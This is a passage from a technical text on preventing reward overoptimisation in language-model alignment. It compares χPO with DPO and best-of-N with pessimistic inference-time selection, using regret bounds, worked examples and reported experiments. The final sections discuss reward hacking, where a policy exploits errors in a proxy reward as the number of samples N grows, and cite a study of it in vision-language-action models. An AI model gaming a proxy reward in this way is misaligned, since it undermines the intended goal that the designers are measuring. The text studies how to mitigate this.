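The single-policy guarantee needs a policy that maximises the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty. One way to get such a policy is to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it with that penalty. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang, Zhan and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, is simpler. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, and needs only a small change to DPO's loss.

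### From DPO to χPO

DPO can replace the reward with β·log w because the two differ only by a prompt-dependent term when the policy is optimal under a KL penalty.

The same substitution fails for a chi-squared penalty on its own. The optimal policy then has w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/2β), which gives zero probability to every response that scores below λ. If one response scores 1 point below λ and another scores 10 points below it, both have w = 0, so the policy does not determine the difference between their rewards.

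Huang, Zhan and colleagues solve this by adding a KL penalty. Without the factor of one half in their definition of the divergence, their objective is

E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·chi-squared − β·KL.

The KL part keeps every response's probability above zero. At the optimum,

r̂ = β·(w + log w) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The function w + log w, which they call the link function, rises steadily from minus infinity to infinity, so each of its values corresponds to exactly one ratio. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the χPO loss for one labelled pair,

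−log σ(clip[β·(w₊ + log w₊) − β·(w₋ + log w₋)]),

where w₊ is the density ratio of the preferred response and w₋ that of the rejected one. The clip keeps the difference between −2R_max and 2R_max, where R_max is again the range of the true reward. DPO's loss is the same without the clip and the two plain w terms.

Those terms matter most when the ratio w is large. With β = 0.05, doubling w from 100 to 200 raises the response's implicit reward by 0.035 under DPO and by 5.03 under χPO. Under χPO, labels that support only a small increase in reward therefore can't raise an already large ratio much further.

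Any policy the training produces is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, β·(w + log w). Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove this for a broad family of penalties. The penalised regret proof therefore applies to χPO, even though the training never calculates a divergence.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem for χPO assumes that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The candidate policies must include the one that would be optimal for the true reward under the same penalty, and no candidate's implicit rewards for two responses to a prompt may differ by more than V_max. Training must also find the candidate with the lowest loss. Let n be the number of comparisons, M the number of candidate policies and

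s = V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(log(M/δ)/n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret relative to every comparator at once is then at most a constant times

√C* · s + β·C* + s²/β.

These are the three terms of the earlier guarantee, with s in place of ε. χPO, unlike DPO, therefore has a guarantee under single-policy coverage.

Adding the KL penalty raises the limit on regret only slightly. In the earlier example with ε = 0.05 and C* = 16, the limit rises from 0.4 to at most 0.43, because the comparator's KL divergence cannot exceed log C*. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also show that the KL penalty can have any positive weight up to that of the chi-squared penalty, with almost no effect on the guarantee.

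The dependence on V_max is a weakness of the direct method, because a neural network may be able to represent policies with extreme ratios. The alternative, χ²-RLHF, avoids this dependence by training an ordinary reward model, whose scores are easy to limit, and then optimising the policy against it. A few responses with very large ratios could dominate a sample estimate of the penalty β·E_π[w], so χ²-RLHF replaces w with w/(1 + ηw), which never exceeds 1/η. The guarantee allows η up to β/(8R_max). With β = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, η can be 0.00625, which limits the term replacing w to 160. χ²-RLHF can also use prompts without labels, which are much cheaper to collect than comparisons.

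### A wrong reward model and four responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues use an example with one prompt and four responses to show how χPO and DPO differ. The reference policy gives probability 1/2 to a safe response and 1/(2n) to each of two rare ones, where n is the number of comparisons. The table shows the case n = 100.

| Response | Share under π_ref | True reward | Wrong reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
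| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The designer knows that one of the last two columns is the true reward, but not which one. The data contain 200 responses, and there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response is among them. In that case, the labels compare only safe and poor responses, on which the two reward models agree. Both models then fit the data equally well, so training may produce the wrong one.

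No method can reliably find the good response from such data. A method could still match a comparator that always gives the safe response, which has a C* of only 2 and a true reward of 0.5. The next table shows the policies that DPO and χPO produce from the wrong reward model and their regret relative to that comparator.

| β | DPO: safe | DPO: bad | DPO: regret | χPO: safe | χPO: bad | χPO: regret |
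|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 88% | 12% | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.50 | 95% | 5% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.30 | 93% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.08 | 78% | 2% | 0.11 |

The wrong model scores the bad response 0.5 higher than the safe one, so DPO multiplies the odds of the bad response against the safe one by e^(0.5/β). The safe response is 100 times as likely as the bad one under the reference policy, but DPO makes the bad response more likely once β is below 0.109. For reference odds of n to 1, the threshold is 1/(2 log n). Under χPO, the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy can be at most 0.5/β higher for the bad response than for the safe one. The safe response's ratio is at most 2, so at β = 0.05 the bad response's ratio is at most 12 and its probability at most 6%.

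At β = 0.1, DPO makes both responses in the data less likely. The probability of the safe response falls from 50% to 40%, and that of the poor one from 49% to 0.3%. Other researchers had noticed that DPO training often lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues point out that their example reproduces this. χPO raises the probability of the safe response at every β in the table.

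In this example, DPO's regret falls to 0.08 at its best setting, with β near 0.22, so the example does not show that DPO fails at every β. χPO's best setting is near 0.07, with a regret of 0.02. To cover every β, Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a second prompt on which the safe response is only slightly better than the others, so that a large β leaves too much probability on the others. They prove that, with a probability of at least 6%, DPO's regret from n comparisons is then at least 1/16 when β is below 1/(2 log n) and at least log 2/(16 log n) when it is above. χPO's regret shrinks far faster, as 1/√n. But DPO's lower limit for the larger values of β is only about 0.003 for a million comparisons, so the proof establishes a difference in rates and not necessarily a large practical loss.

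Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the example requires training to change the model's parameters for responses that never appear in the data. If each response had its own parameters, gradient-based training would not change those of the unseen responses. A language model's responses share parameters, so training on some responses changes others, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues attribute the failure to this kind of generalisation. Their example is still a worst case, because it assumes that training resolves the tie in favour of the wrong model.

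The theorem's constants, which the χPO paper gives in an appendix, are too large to predict these results. With two candidate policies, rewards between 0 and 1, C* = 2, δ = 0.05 and the best possible β, the bound on regret drops below 0.5, the regret of always giving a worthless response, only after nearly 10 million comparisons.

### Setting β

β needs to be small enough for the policy to reach good responses, but large enough to limit how much it exploits the reward model's errors. To balance the two, the theorem sets β proportional to s/√C*. A designer who doesn't know C* can set β proportional to s instead. Both values halve when the number of comparisons quadruples.

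A designer who copies a value of β from one method to another has to adjust it because the penalties differ. The best chi-squared β in the earlier example was 0.00625, which corresponds to about 0.0125 in χPO because χPO halves the chi-squared term. For small changes in policy, the two terms in χPO's penalty are about equal, so the penalty is roughly twice as strong as DPO's at the same β.

The value of β that gives the √C* rate against every comparator at once depends on the coefficient and true reward of every candidate policy, which the designer does not know. The preference loss is little help in finding this value. Every policy in the table above implies the same reward model, so all eight have the same loss on the data, although their regrets range from 0.03 to 0.50. Held-out comparisons of safe and poor responses would not separate them either. The designer has to train policies at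 several values of β and judge their responses with something closer to the true reward, such as human ratings.

### The summarisation experiment

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They took Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters that was already fine-tuned for summarising, and trained it on 92,900 labelled pairs. GPT-4o then judged the trained model's summaries of 512 posts against reference summaries. The table gives the average win rate over three runs with different random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

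| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, a standard setting for DPO, the difference of 0.7 points is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a weaker penalty. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries lose almost every comparison after four epochs, while χPO's still win about half. χPO can also overoptimise, since its win rate at β = 0.05 falls by 8.5 points between the first epoch and the fourth.

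χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence at the same β. Its stronger penalty could account for part of its advantage, and the experiment did not include DPO with a β above 0.05.

Not all the runs used the theorem's link function. The ratio w for a whole summary can be enormous. It is about 485 million if each token in a 200-token summary is 0.1 nats more likely than under the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues found that such ratios could make training unstable, so they capped the exponent and tried a gentler link that replaces w with w^(1/4). They used a small grid search to choose between the two links and between two weights for the logarithm. Their listed settings suggest that only the two-epoch runs at β = 0.05 used w itself.

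The gentler link corresponds to a penalty based on the Rényi divergence of order 1.25, which is weaker than chi-squared. By Hölder's inequality, order 1.25 pairs with the fifth moment of the reward error, so this penalty protects less against rare, large errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say that their proof extends to such penalties with a slower rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalties stronger than KL in general than for chi-squared in particular. It is also small and covers one task, and GPT-4o's verdict is itself a proxy for summary quality.

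### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, try to make DPO pessimistic in a different way, by adding a supervised term to the loss that rewards the policy for giving high probability to good responses, such as the preferred ones in the data.

Liu, Lu and colleagues give an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is then log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which is smallest when π(b) is zero. The loss does not depend on how the policy then divides probability between a and c, so DPO may give half of it to c, the worst response. With the supervised term, the best policy always returns a. They add that changing β only rescales the gradient from each training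 pair, while the supervised term also changes its direction.

The supervised term comes from a game between the designer and an adversary. The designer picks a policy, and the adversary answers with a reward model that fits the preference data reasonably well but gives that policy a low score. A policy that does well in this game is pessimistic, and its regret shrinks as 1/√n if the data cover the comparator policy. The game is hard to solve for a language model, but if the adversary moves first, the problem reduces to DPO's loss plus the supervised term.

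The dispute is about when the order of moves makes no difference. Liu, Lu and colleagues describe the conditions for this as mild. Huang, Zhan and colleagues reply that the known proofs require the class of reward models to be convex, meaning that the average of any two models in the class is also in the class, and that neural networks do not meet this requirement.

The four-response example shows how convexity helps. If the class contains only the two reward models in the table, the safe response has the same probability under both resulting policies, and so does the poor one. The data contain only these two responses, so the supervised term is the same for both policies, and the method may return the one that favours the bad response. If the class also contains the average of the two models, which gives a reward of 0.5 to the safe response and to each rare one, the adversary chooses that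 average. At β = 0.1 the policy then gives the safe response 97% of the time and the bad one 1%.

Experiments are needed to tell whether a large neural network behaves more like the two-model class or the convex one. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that their method consistently beat DPO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr series. Rashidinejad and Tian got mixed results from a similar combination.

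### Preference data from another model

The χPO theorem does not cover training on a public dataset of responses from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO can fail in this case even when the trained model's divergence from the initial model stays small.

In their construction, two responses have a true reward of 1 and one has a true reward of 0. The initial model gives each good response a probability of 42% and the bad one 16%. Nearly all of the n comparisons are between the two good responses, and the bad one appears in about one comparison. The probability is at least 9.9% that it appears exactly once and wins by chance. For any β up to 1/3, χPO then raises the bad response's probability to a third, the most that the setup allows, and the average true reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67. DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without the reference policy, fail in the same way at every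 setting of their parameters.

C relative to the initial model is only 1.24 for the final policy, so the chi-squared penalty for the change is small. But the labels provide information on the distribution of responses in the data, which differs from the initial model. Relative to that distribution, C is about 220 when n is 1,000, because the bad response makes up only 1 in 2,000 of the responses in the data. The case is therefore an argument against measuring drift from the wrong distribution. Rashidinejad and Tian accept that it does not contradict the χPO theorem, but they criticise the theorem's assumption for excluding a common way of training models.

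They also construct a case in which the initial model is already as good as any candidate. It gives the best response 58% of the time, but that response appears in only one comparison, which it loses by chance. DPO, DPO with a supervised loss, and χPO with β up to 1 all make the model give that response less often, and the average true reward drops by more than 0.1. Ordinary pessimism does not help, because it makes a method avoid responses with little support in the data, including good ones.

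Rashidinejad and Tian's own method, POWER-DL, replaces the divergence penalty with a term that rewards varied responses. It also includes a supervised loss, and it adjusts the labels during training so that pairs with little data hardly move the model from its initial preferences. They compared it with other methods on Llama-3-8B. The table gives win rates, corrected for response length, against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

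| Prompts | Source of the labelled responses | Initial model | DPO | DPO plus supervised loss | χPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Existing dataset | 8.0% | 18.5% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 31.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Existing dataset | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.1% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Initial model | 33.4% | 40.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Initial model | 33.4% | 44.2% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 49.0% |

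χPO did much worse than DPO on the existing datasets and about as well when the responses came from the initial model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it beat DPO by 6 points in the third row's setting and lost by 4 in the fourth's. This pattern fits the theory, which applies only when the initial model generates the data. Even then the match was rough, because a reward model picked the best and worst of five or ten samples to form each pair.

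χPO did well in the Pythia experiment, where the summaries did not come from Pythia either, so the source of the data cannot be the whole explanation. A stronger penalty also holds back useful changes, and the initial models in the first two rows had much to learn. These results come from the developers of a competing method, but they weaken the case for χPO as a general replacement for DPO. χPO's clearest benefit so far is that it tolerates overlong training and a β that is too small.

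### Preferences that no reward can describe

All the guarantees above assume that a single true reward explains the labels. Real preferences can form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can reproduce that. The usual goal then is a minimax winner, the policy whose win rate against its strongest rival is as high as possible.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is no longer enough. They construct two problems that differ only in the labellers' preferences. In both, the reference policy covers a minimax winner well, with a maximum ratio of at most 2. Yet for any method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the problems some rival policy beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

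For example, suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and never produces C, and labellers are evenly split between A and B. In one world, C always beats B but beats A only 25% of the time. In the other, A and B swap roles. A is a minimax winner in the first world and B in the second, but the data look identical in both. Whatever policy the designer chooses, some rival beats it at least 58% of the time in one of the two worlds.

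This problem could not arise with a true reward, because A and B would have equal rewards and either would have zero regret relative to the other, however good C was. Regret compares the learned policy only with a policy that the data cover, whereas a minimax winner must not lose to any other policy, including those that the data do not cover.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues partly solve this problem with a version of χPO that repeatedly trains the policy against its own earlier versions, using a preference model fitted to the data. The learned policy is close to a minimax winner if its strongest rival always has a nearly equal substitute that the reference policy covers. This condition is weaker than all-policy coverage but stronger than coverage of a single good policy, and it fails in the case with A, B and C.

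## Selecting among sampled responses

χPO imposes its penalty by changing the model's weights. A designer can instead leave the model alone and choose among sampled responses. Best-of-N is the simplest way to do this, but its only setting, N, has two opposite effects. More draws make it likelier that a good response appears, and also likelier that a response with a badly inflated score appears.

The earlier example with three kinds of response shows both effects. One reference response in 400 is flawed but gets the highest proxy reward, one in 16 is good, and the rest are ordinary. Best-of-N returns a flawed response if it draws one, otherwise a good one if it draws one, and otherwise an ordinary one. Its average true reward is therefore 0.9 × 0.9975^N − 0.4 × 0.935^N.

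| N | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 38 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 256 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The true reward peaks at N = 38. By N = 256 it has fallen below the reference policy's, although the proxy reward is still rising.

### The two terms in the regret

Huang, Block and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N by comparing it with a hypothetical selector that applies rejection sampling to the same N draws and has access to the comparator policy. Let w* be the comparator's density ratio and M its largest value. The selector goes through the draws in order, accepts each with probability w*/M and returns the first it accepts. The accepted response has exactly the comparator's distribution. On average the selector accepts one draw in M, so the chance that it rejects all N is at most e^(−N/M).

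Best-of-N returns the draw with the highest proxy reward, so its proxy reward is at least that of any response the selector accepts. It can therefore do worse than the comparator only if the selector finds nothing to accept or the proxy misjudges one of the two responses. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, this gives

regret ≤ R_max · e^(−N/M) + √C* · ε + √C_N · ε,

where C_N is the coefficient of best-of-N, about N/2. Huang, Block and colleagues use the simpler limit C_N ≤ N, so √N · ε appears in their results.

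For example, the comparator that picks at random from the best sixteenth of reference responses has M = C* = 16. With ε = 0.05 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.71 at N = 16, falls to about 0.50 near N = 50, and rises to 1.33 at N = 1,024, where it is useless because it exceeds R_max.

Many comparators have a far larger maximum ratio than this one. The proof then uses a smaller M and caps the acceptance probability at 1. The selector now returns responses with ratios above M less often than the comparator does. The probability lost in this way is E_ref[max(0, w* − M)], known as the E_M-divergence. It is at most C*/(4M), because w − M ≤ w²/(4M) for every w. A large M loses less probability but makes the selector accept fewer draws. Setting M slightly below N, by a logarithmic factor, keeps both losses small. The result is that, for N above a constant times C* · log(R_max/ε),

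regret ≲ R_max · C* · log(R_max/ε) / N + √N · ε,

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms are equal when

N = (R_max · C*/ε)^(2/3),

and each is then (R_max · C* · ε²)^(1/3). The best regret this bound allows therefore shrinks as ε^(2/3), whereas a chi-squared penalty gives a regret proportional to ε. If the proxy becomes 100 times as accurate, the first guarantee improves about 22-fold and the second 100-fold. Since ε shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled comparisons, halving the best-of-N guarantee takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four.

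### Why tuning N does not remove the slower rate

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot improve on this rate in general, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses one problem where best-of-N performs poorly if N is large and another where it performs poorly if N is small.

In the first problem, the reference policy returns a good response half the time and a trap with probability 1/(2N). The trap's true reward is √N · ε lower than the good response's, but the proxy scores it highest. Because the trap is rare, it adds only ε²/2 to the proxy's mean squared error. The trap appears among N draws with probability at least 39%, and best-of-N then returns it. The regret is at least 0.39 · √N · ε relative to a comparator with C* = 2, as long as √N · ε is at most 1.

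Whatever N the designer chooses, some proxy with error ε leads to high regret. This does not imply that regret keeps growing for every proxy, because the trap's probability depends on N. Huang, Block and colleagues point out that in practice nobody may know where overoptimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt.

The second problem has responses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The reference policy gives response i a probability of 3/4^i. The comparator gives it 1/2^i up to i = 20 and keeps the density ratio constant after that. The comparator's C* is only 7.7, although its maximum density ratio is about a million. Suppose that responses numbered 6 or higher have a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. The comparator returns one of these good responses 3.1% of the time, but 16 draws from the reference policy contain one at most 1.6% of the time. A selection rule can only return one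 of the sampled responses, so every rule has a regret of at least 0.016, even with a perfect proxy. Changing the number at which the good responses start gives a regret of at least 1/(4N) whenever N is a power of two up to about half a million.

A designer who uses best-of-N therefore risks a regret of about 1/N in one problem or √N · ε in the other. Even the best choice of N leaves a regret of order ε^(2/3).

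This conclusion depends on the comparator's maximum ratio, C*_max, being very large. If C*_max is small, the failure term e^(−N/C*_max) falls exponentially in N, so an N only a logarithmic factor above C*_max is enough. The regret is then at most a constant times √(C*_max · ε² · log(R_max/ε)), which is almost proportional to ε.

Answers that are either right or wrong satisfy this condition whenever the reference policy is right reasonably often. The best comparator samples at random from the reference policy's correct responses. If a fraction p of the reference policy's responses are correct, the comparator's density ratio is 1/p on every correct response, so C* and C*_max both equal 1/p. Tuned best-of-N is then close to the best that any method can guarantee.

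### Choosing with a chi-squared penalty

*InferenceTimePessimism*, the alternative that Huang, Block and colleagues propose, samples approximately from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. They halve the divergence in that penalty, so their β is twice the chi-squared β used earlier, and the optimal density ratio is max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β). The rest of this discussion of their method uses their β. The method has four steps:

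1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average one over the sample.
3. Calculate M = (R_max − λ)/β, the weight of a response with the highest possible score.
4. Draw responses from the reference policy again, up to N of them, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M. Return the first one accepted, or one extra draw if all N fail.

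Suppose that N = 5, R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, and that the five proxy rewards are 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The weights must add up to 5, so the amounts by which rewards exceed λ must add up to 5β = 0.5. If all five rewards were above λ, then λ would be (2.9 − 0.5)/5 = 0.48, but two of the rewards are lower than that. Leaving out the lowest reward gives (2.7 − 0.5)/4 = 0.55, which is still above 0.40. Leaving out 0.40 as well gives (2.3 − 0.5)/3 = 0.60, and the three remaining rewards are all higher. So λ = 0.60 and M = (1 − 0.60)/0.1 = 4.

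| Proxy reward | Weight | Chance of acceptance when drawn | Share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the reference policy produces these five responses equally often. The resulting policy has C = 1.9, whereas always returning the top response would give C = 5. The method accepts one draw in four on average, so it has a 24% chance of rejecting all five draws in the last step and would need 17 draws to bring that chance below 1%. A real run needs a larger N, both for this reason and because five scores give a poor estimate of λ.

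### Why a larger N is safe

The regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times

√C* · ε + β · C* + ε²/β,

provided that N is at least about R_max/β, up to a logarithmic factor. These are the same three terms as for training with a chi-squared penalty. With β proportional to ε/√C*, the regret is at most a constant times √C* · ε, which matches the general lower limit.

N does not appear in this bound because the target policy depends only on β. Its density ratio is at most 1 + R_max/β for any N. Drawing more responses makes the estimate of λ more accurate and reduces the chance that the method rejects every response, but it does not make the method favour high scores more strongly. With best-of-N, the maximum density ratio grows with N.

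In the example with flawed responses, the best β in this convention is 0.0125, which gives a threshold of 0.71 and an M of 23. With a large N, the method matches the 0.85 true reward of the penalised policy in the earlier example, while best-of-N almost always returns a flawed response. The method accepts one draw in 23 on average, so the chance that it rejects 100 in a row is about 1%.

The guarantee is a lower bound on performance. Huang, Block and colleagues note that if the method starts out above this bound, its performance may fall as the number of samples, N, grows, but not below the bound. They suggest making N as large as the budget allows and tuning only β.

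The best β requires about R_max · √C*/ε draws, up to a logarithmic factor. As ε shrinks, this number grows as 1/ε, slightly faster than the ε^(−2/3) of tuned best-of-N. In the problem with numbered responses, every selection rule can lose 1/(4N), so no method can guarantee a regret of order ε with fewer than about 1/ε draws.

Rejection sampling can also imitate a KL-penalised policy, but it may need an enormous number of draws. M must be at least that policy's maximum ratio, which can approach e^(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the sampler might accept only about one in 485 million draws, compared with one in 21 for the chi-squared policy. The resulting policy would still lack the single-policy guarantee.

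### Experiments on mathematics and science questions

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Their four reward models ranged from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and drew repeated subsamples from them. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

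The next table shows results on GSM8K with N = 2¹³ (8,192). Each figure is the change in accuracy as a percentage of the base model's accuracy. Standard errors range from about 0.8 to 2.0.

| Base model | OASST: InferenceTimePessimism | OASST: best-of-N | ARMO-RM: InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM: best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.87% | −5.61% | +12.44% | +13.12% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.25% | −3.06% | +4.79% | +5.87% |
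| Mistral-7B | +4.15% | −12.10% | +53.19% | +63.69% |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.20% | −4.35% | +29.66% | +30.49% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N made every base model worse, while InferenceTimePessimism avoided the damage. With the strong one, best-of-N beat InferenceTimePessimism in every comparison, with a clear lead for Mistral-7B. Huang, Block and colleagues found that the answer ARMO-RM scored highest among Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K question was correct. On such a question, best-of-N always succeeds once N is large enough, so a penalty cannot help and may hurt.

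Many of the other differences are too small to mean much. With Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, the two methods scored almost the same for one of the middle-sized reward models (12.03% and 12.12%) and differed by 1.5 points for the other. On MMLU, the standard errors were about 5 points or more, so InferenceTimePessimism's lead of 14.29% to 7.57% is weak evidence. There was no clear difference between the methods in a small trial on AlpacaEval 2.0, with 128 questions and five repeats.

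The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the table uses its best β but a fixed N for best-of-N. With N = 1, best-of-N is the base model, with a change of 0%, which would have removed most of the gap for Phi-3-Mini with OASST. Huang, Block and colleagues say that the two methods perform similarly when N is well tuned. Another paper co-written by Block, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), describes tuned best-of-N as mostly better in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed.

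Tuned best-of-N may have done so well because answers were scored only as right or wrong, which makes C* and C*_max equal. Huang, Block and colleagues expect a larger difference under finer measures, such as whether each step of a proof is correct, but did not test this. The experiments therefore support InferenceTimePessimism mainly as protection against a weak reward model and an N that is too large. That protection depends on β. With Mistral-7B, a range of β values reduced overoptimisation, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning. Small values of β also slightly lowered accuracy when N was small, because the experiments used best-of-N whenever InferenceTimePessimism accepted no response.

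### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). It is close to best-of-N when β is small and to the reference policy when β is large. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a fixed β, the method approaches the KL-penalised policy at a rate of 1/N. If C is the concentrability coefficient of that policy, the KL divergence from it to soft best-of-N is at most log(1 + (C − 1)/N). This bound guarantees that the two policies are close only when N is well above C, which can be in the millions when β is small.

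Increasing N therefore does not make soft best-of-N ever greedier, but the policy it approaches may itself have a very large C. The regret bound of Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, reflects this weakness. The comparator is the policy that always returns the best response by true reward. The bound has three parts:

- a reward error multiplied by √C₁ + √C₂, where 1/C₁ is the reference probability of the responses the proxy scores highest and 1/C₂ that of the truly best ones;
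- a sampling loss that shrinks as N grows;
- a cost of β · log C₂ for softening the choice.

C₁ is the coefficient for the policy that exploits the proxy most, so this bound is not a guarantee under single-policy coverage. In the example with flawed responses, C₁ is 400 and C₂ is 16. The reward error in this bound weights large mistakes more heavily than ε does, so it is at least 0.05. The first part of the bound is then at least 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so the bound is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

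For ordinary best-of-N, Aminian and colleagues replace the reward error with B, the largest error on any response. Their bound doesn't grow with N, but it is looser than necessary because it includes the factors √C₁ and √C₂. The proxy's error on any policy is at most B, so the regret is at most 2B plus the sampling loss. They also give a condition under which soft best-of-N has a lower bound on regret than best-of-N, although this doesn't prove that its regret is lower.

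Their experiment is more direct evidence. They used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with another language model as the judge. When the reward model was weak, best-of-N's responses got worse at large N, and softening the choice reduced the decline.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the same idea on models that turn images and instructions into actions. It compares best-of-N with four degrees of softening, using 75 candidates and 60 cases, each repeated ten times. No single setting gave both the highest number of safe task completions and the fewest constraint violations for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

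The tail-based method of Hsu and colleagues moves between best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism, which they treat as optimistic and pessimistic extremes.

### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block question whether expected true reward is the right target. Developers often evaluate chat models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to another. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the proxy's error by ε_pw, the share of pairs of reference responses that it ranks differently from the true reward, with ties counting as half. Multiplying the proxy by a positive constant changes ε but leaves ε_pw and the response returned by best-of-N unchanged.

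They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate when ε_pw is small. A simple bound shows how N matters. If there are no ties, best-of-N beats a reference response N/(N + 1) of the time according to the proxy. Since its maximum ratio is N, the proxy overstates this win rate by at most N · ε_pw. The true win rate is therefore at least

N/(N + 1) − N · ε_pw.

If the proxy misranks 1% of pairs, this lower bound on the win rate peaks at 81% when N = 9. It falls to 78% at N = 16 and drops below 50% at N = 48.

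Best-of-N can therefore still overoptimise when the target is win rate. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose a version that penalises the E_M-divergence, which measures only the probability by which a policy exceeds M times the reference. With suitable tuning, it is also optimal, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. They prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have arbitrarily worse win-rate regret than their version. Rescaling the rewards changes the effect of the chi-squared penalty but not the win rate. If every reward shrinks tenfold, the same β penalises movement away from the reference ten times as heavily relative to the rewards.

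These results are consistent with those of Huang, Block and colleagues, because the two papers bound different losses. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small ε_pw does not guarantee small regret in expected true reward. Win rate counts a slightly worse response and a dangerous one as equal losses, so it is a poor target when rare, serious mistakes matter most.

| Method | Measure of proxy error | Target | Effect of a very large N on the guarantee |
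|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | ε | Expected true reward | Becomes useless |
| InferenceTimePessimism | ε | Expected true reward | None, for a fixed β |
| Soft best-of-N | An average dominated by large errors | Expected true reward | None, for a fixed β, but it depends on coverage of the proxy's favourite responses |
| Best-of-N | ε_pw | Win rate | Becomes useless |
| Best-of-N with an E_M penalty | ε_pw | Win rate | None, with suitable tuning |

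### Finding N from true-reward labels

A designer who can obtain some true-reward labels may not need a worst-case bound. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as what happens when a parameter such as N passes a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. Its method, HedgeTune, tunes N or the degree of softening to avoid reward hacking.

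One labelled sample is enough to estimate the effect of every N. Let g(u) be the average true reward of reference responses whose proxy rank is u. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

∫₀¹ g(u) · N · u^(N−1) du,

because N · u^(N−1) is its density ratio. The designer can estimate g from labelled reference responses and choose the N that makes the integral largest. For the example with flawed responses, this calculation gives the table at the start of this section and N = 38.

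The labelled sample must include enough of the highest-ranked responses. In that example, a random sample of 400 labelled responses has a 37% chance of containing no flawed one, in which case the designer would conclude that a larger N is always better. Labelling extra responses with high proxy scores finds the problem with fewer labels than enlarging the random sample. The best N also varies between prompts, so a value tuned on the average may be too large for some of them.

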